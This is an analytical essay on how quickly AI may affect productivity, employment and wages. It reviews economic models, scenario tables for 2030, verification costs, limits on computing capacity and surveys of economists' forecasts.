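Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal". In their clearest example, medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, so patients could wait almost as long as before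 for new drugs.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the obstacles to AI adoption as permanent. They ask whether regulators could speed up clinical trials, for example by accepting more tests run on computers instead of patients. Other obstacles are deliberate choices, such as bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Governments could reverse these choices in a year or keep them for decades, and the history of electricity doesn't help much in predicting which they will do.

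A company that starts with AI can avoid a slow reorganization because it has no old procedures to change. Among American manufacturers, AI seems to have helped younger firms and hurt older ones. If new firms can take customers from old ones quickly, the economy doesn't have to wait for the old ones to adapt. Experience with computers suggests that this can happen but takes time. Firms founded in 1978 or later took two decades to reach 42 percent of payroll jobs, and many of them would have existed without computers.

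### Checking AI's work

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI has a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. A spreadsheet can spread a user's mistake, but it doesn't get the arithmetic wrong. Language models can give wrong answers that look right, so anyone accountable for the result has to check it, and checking takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this burden the verification tax.

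Frey's examples show how much the work of instructing AI and checking its output varies. A large study of customer support found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average. The tasks were standardized, so it was easy to see whether an answer was good. In a randomized trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI tools made them about 19 percent slower, mostly because they spent time writing instructions, waiting for output and correcting it. In spring 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers were the first to catch the errors.

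The programming result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since the trial used tools from early 2025 and models have improved a lot since then. Programmers can also check much of their code automatically by running tests. For tasks like this, people who expect fast effects can reasonably argue that checking AI's work takes less time as models become more reliable and tests improve.

The need to check AI's work looks more likely to last where the law holds a particular person responsible. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a lawyer or doctor may still have to review the output. Courts, insurers and professional bodies write the rules for such work, and those rules change more slowly than models do. Frey also points out that agents can do more damage than chatbots when they fail, since they can move money or delete a database.

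Frey adds that firms may save money by hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later find that too few people have the expertise to check what AI produces. If so, the recent fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations could slow later gains from AI.

Radiology is a well-known case of a forecast that was mostly right about the technology but wrong about jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, and that there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare results with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. An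 aging population has also raised demand for them. Radiology can't show what will happen to other occupations, and jobs that consist mostly of one task, like telephone operating, are much less protected from automation.

### Limits on computing capacity

Even free and perfect software needs computers to run on, and some computer parts are already scarce. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will slow AI's progress before 2030, but equally plausible that progress will continue at its current pace or accelerate. Companies have announced that they will invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers.

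Scarce computing capacity would affect pay as well as speed. Korinek and colleagues vary how much the supply of capital, including computers, grows when its return rises. The table compares their most extreme scenario for 2030 with an economy without AI.

| Percentage rise in capital supplied for a 1 percent rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (their main assumption) | +32.4% | +9.7% |
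| 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and workers get less of the gain. Allen explained Engels' pause in a similar way. A shortage of computing capacity is a reason to expect slower growth from AI, but it would not necessarily protect average pay.

### Why job losses may appear before new jobs

If AI makes a company's existing support team twice as fast, the company can reduce the team's hours as soon as the system works, because it already has customers and a queue of requests. It can't double its sales as quickly. A person who uses the same AI to start a software business may have a working prototype within days, but still has to make it reliable, find customers and earn enough to hire someone.

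Esposito and Zhang express this difference with a simple formula. If AI leads people to start $\Delta E$ extra projects a year, and a share $\nu$ of unfinished projects turns into working products each year, then soon after the start the number of extra products is roughly

$$\Delta M_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu\,\Delta E\,t^2$$

If founders started 100 extra projects a year and finished a fifth of those in progress each year, they would have started 50 after six months but finished only two or three. After a year they would have started 100 and finished about ten. The savings at existing firms don't require such a buildup.

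Much of the early work also doesn't appear in payroll data, because founders do it themselves or pay contractors. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang calculate that the extra businesses earned about as much as 1.3 million payroll jobs pay. But most of these businesses are part-time, and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase.

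Job losses don't always come before job gains. Online publishing added many jobs before newspapers began to shrink quickly. But losses are usually easier to notice, because they are concentrated in occupations that already have a name and a statistical code.

### The same gain, all at once or over seven years

Esposito and Zhang also simulate how the speed of AI's arrival changes its effect on jobs. In their model, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing, and starting a new project takes 25 percent less effort. They vary whether the efficiency gain arrives at once or over seven years, roughly the pace of adoption since GPT-2, and whether existing producers can expand their sales immediately or only gradually. In the gradual case, producers who want to expand close half of the gap between their current and desired sales in about three and a half years.

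The table compares hired hours, meaning paid work by employees, with the same economy without the AI gain.

| | Gain at once, sales expand at once | Gain at once, sales expand slowly | Gain over seven years, sales expand slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in hired hours | 0.07% | 4.58% | 0.23% |
| Time of the largest fall | Immediately | Immediately | After about 3.8 years |
| Hours back to their old path | After about 4.1 years | After about 3.0 years | After about 6.8 years |
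| Hours after 15 years | +0.27% | +0.32% | +0.32% |

A fall of 4.58 percent would be a severe recession. It happens only if both conditions in the middle column hold, because hours barely fall if firms can sell more as soon as their costs drop, or if AI spreads slowly enough for new work to replace the old. Recovery comes sooner in the sudden case partly because real wages drop by more than 9 percent at first, which gives firms a reason to expand. In the seven-year case, wages fall by only 0.1 percent.

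If the gain spreads over two years and existing producers expand at the table's slow pace or slower, hours fall by 1.1 to 1.9 percent. If it spreads over five years or more, hours fall by no more than 1 percent in any version of the model. Fast adoption can therefore hurt workers in the short run even when the eventual outcome is the same.

The small long-run gain in hours depends on an assumption about how people respond to higher incomes. If they prefer somewhat more free time as they get richer, hours are still about half a percent lower after 15 years, even though people can buy more. In the version where sales expand at once, consumption after 15 years is 5.7 percent higher if the supply of computing responds little to its price, and 8.0 percent higher if it responds a lot.

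American payrolls haven't fallen by anything like 4.6 percent, so Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI did not arrive suddenly. That rules out only a sudden gain as large as the one they assumed, because a smaller one would have cut fewer hours. They also simulate only one improvement, but AI models keep getting better, and overlapping gains could keep hours below their old path for longer than seven years.

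The seven-year case would be almost impossible to see in national data. In a country with 160 million payroll jobs, 0.23 percent is about 370,000 jobs. Spread over nearly four years, that is roughly 8,000 a month, far less than normal monthly variation. A payroll series with no visible effect is therefore consistent with both a slow effect and no effect. A slow effect should appear first within occupations, in the hiring of beginners. The gap in young people's employment fits this pattern, but it has other possible causes.

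Delayed statistics can also make a slow transition look worse than it is. If new work takes one to three years on average to appear in payroll records, the measured fall in the seven-year case is 0.6 to 1.0 percent instead of 0.23 percent, and the measured recovery can come as late as the twelfth year. An economist who relied on payrolls could report net job losses for years after paid work had fully recovered.

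### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model that turns assumptions about AI into paths for output, pay and unemployment. They ran it for three scenarios and did not assign probabilities to them. All three scenarios begin in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that at that point AI could affect 14 percent of the work people do, and that people used AI for about 10 percent of that work.

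| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
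| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three assumptions determine most of the growth. The gain in total factor productivity is roughly

$$0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

where 0.6 is labor's share of income, $m$ is the share of work AI can affect, $d$ is the share of that work people do with AI, and $a$ is the productivity gain in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in the three scenarios). This gives 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent, close to the 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent in the full model. GDP rises by more because firms also add capital.

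The speed of adoption is the largest single reason for the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios, because $d$ doubles while $m$ and $a$ each rise by half. AI's own capabilities matter more between the substantial and extreme scenarios, where $a$ rises by 78 percent, $m$ by 67 percent and $d$ by 50 percent. The history of earlier technologies affects the scenarios through $d$, which Korinek and colleagues kept below the recent pace of chatbot adoption, partly because those technologies spread much more slowly.

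The effects on workers depend on other assumptions, including how hard it is to change occupation and how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, pay in cognitive occupations is 42 percent lower than without AI, and 2.6 percent of these workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, pay is 2.8 percent higher and 24 percent are unemployed. The same technology on the same timetable could therefore affect almost only pay or almost only jobs. Recent American payroll data look more like the case of slowly adjusting wages, since young people's employment changed while base pay didn't.

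The model leaves out several things that could make the transition worse, such as the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs. It also assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the normal wage in their new one, which contradicts the evidence on displaced workers. But it might understate growth, because it also leaves out robots and allows only a small boost to research.

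Anthropic published the scenarios through its research institute, and it has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, which would need something like the extreme scenario. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics and a coauthor of the scenarios, currently sees no significant impact from AI on the American labor market. Both could be right, since Amodei was talking about the next five years.

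### Low estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports it as about 0.07 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year. That would add up to about 0.7 percent over ten years, which the modest scenario reaches by 2030.

Acemoglu's figure is low mainly because he counts few tasks as both valuable and ready for reliable automation. He made the estimate in 2024, before agents could carry out long pieces of work, so his task count is probably too low now. The overall figure could still be about right if adoption stays shallow, since a large $m$ multiplied by a small $d$ is still small.

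In 2023, the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth, which is at the high end of forecasts published before AI agents. Korinek and colleagues place their "substantial" scenario near forecasts of this size.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid scenario. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

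The economists' median forecast for GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5 percent a year, half a point above typical official forecasts. Their reasons for caution included adoption lags and the history of general purpose technologies. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent.

Growth in the survey's rapid case is 3.3 percent, less than a quarter of the 15.4 percent a year that the extreme scenario reaches by 2030. Yet the rapid case assumes more capable AI, including robots that can work in any home or factory. Capability can't explain the difference, so the economists must expect either that firms will take much longer to use such systems or that the systems will add less to output once firms use them.

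Their long-run answers point more to the second explanation. If they expected a long wait followed by a surge, they would forecast much faster growth by the late 2040s, but their median forecast for that period is only 3.5 percent, even with rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, the median economist also expects the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from about 62 percent now to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the figure for 2030 is 59.3 percent, so more than a third of the fall would come in the first five years.

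The forecasts are very uncertain. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the economists' range for 2050 is 45.5 to 61 percent if AI progress is rapid. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those contacted. The survey also predates most of the AI advances of 2026.

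By July 2026, hundreds of economists had signed an open letter saying that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years and put many people out of work (ABC7 San Francisco, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). Near-term forecasts stayed mild. In a summer 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab survey of economists, 52 percent expected AI to be at least a slight drag on employment over the next year, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect. Fifty-seven percent expected downward pressure on college graduates' wages.

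### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. AI's technical progress is therefore unlikely to settle the argument.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. The two groups therefore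 seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Disagreements among economists look different, perhaps because economists have thought more about why capable technology might have small effects.

AI researchers expect a much longer delay than either group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey whose median forecasts were that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but that full automation of labor would come only in 2116. Taken literally, these dates imply a 69-year delay between capability and deployment, longer than any measured for electricity or computers. The survey is weak evidence, because small changes in the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the forecast date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

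### When the scenarios could be told apart

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek predicts that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, diffusion and productivity gains are moving. That may be too soon to judge diffusion, because almost all of the divergence between the model's scenarios comes after 2027. Under its adoption curves, by the end of that year people would be using AI for about 14 percent of the work it can affect in the modest scenario, 19 percent in the substantial one and 25 percent in the extreme one. Surveys would have to tell these levels apart, but existing surveys of American AI use differ from each other by much more than the gaps between the scenarios.
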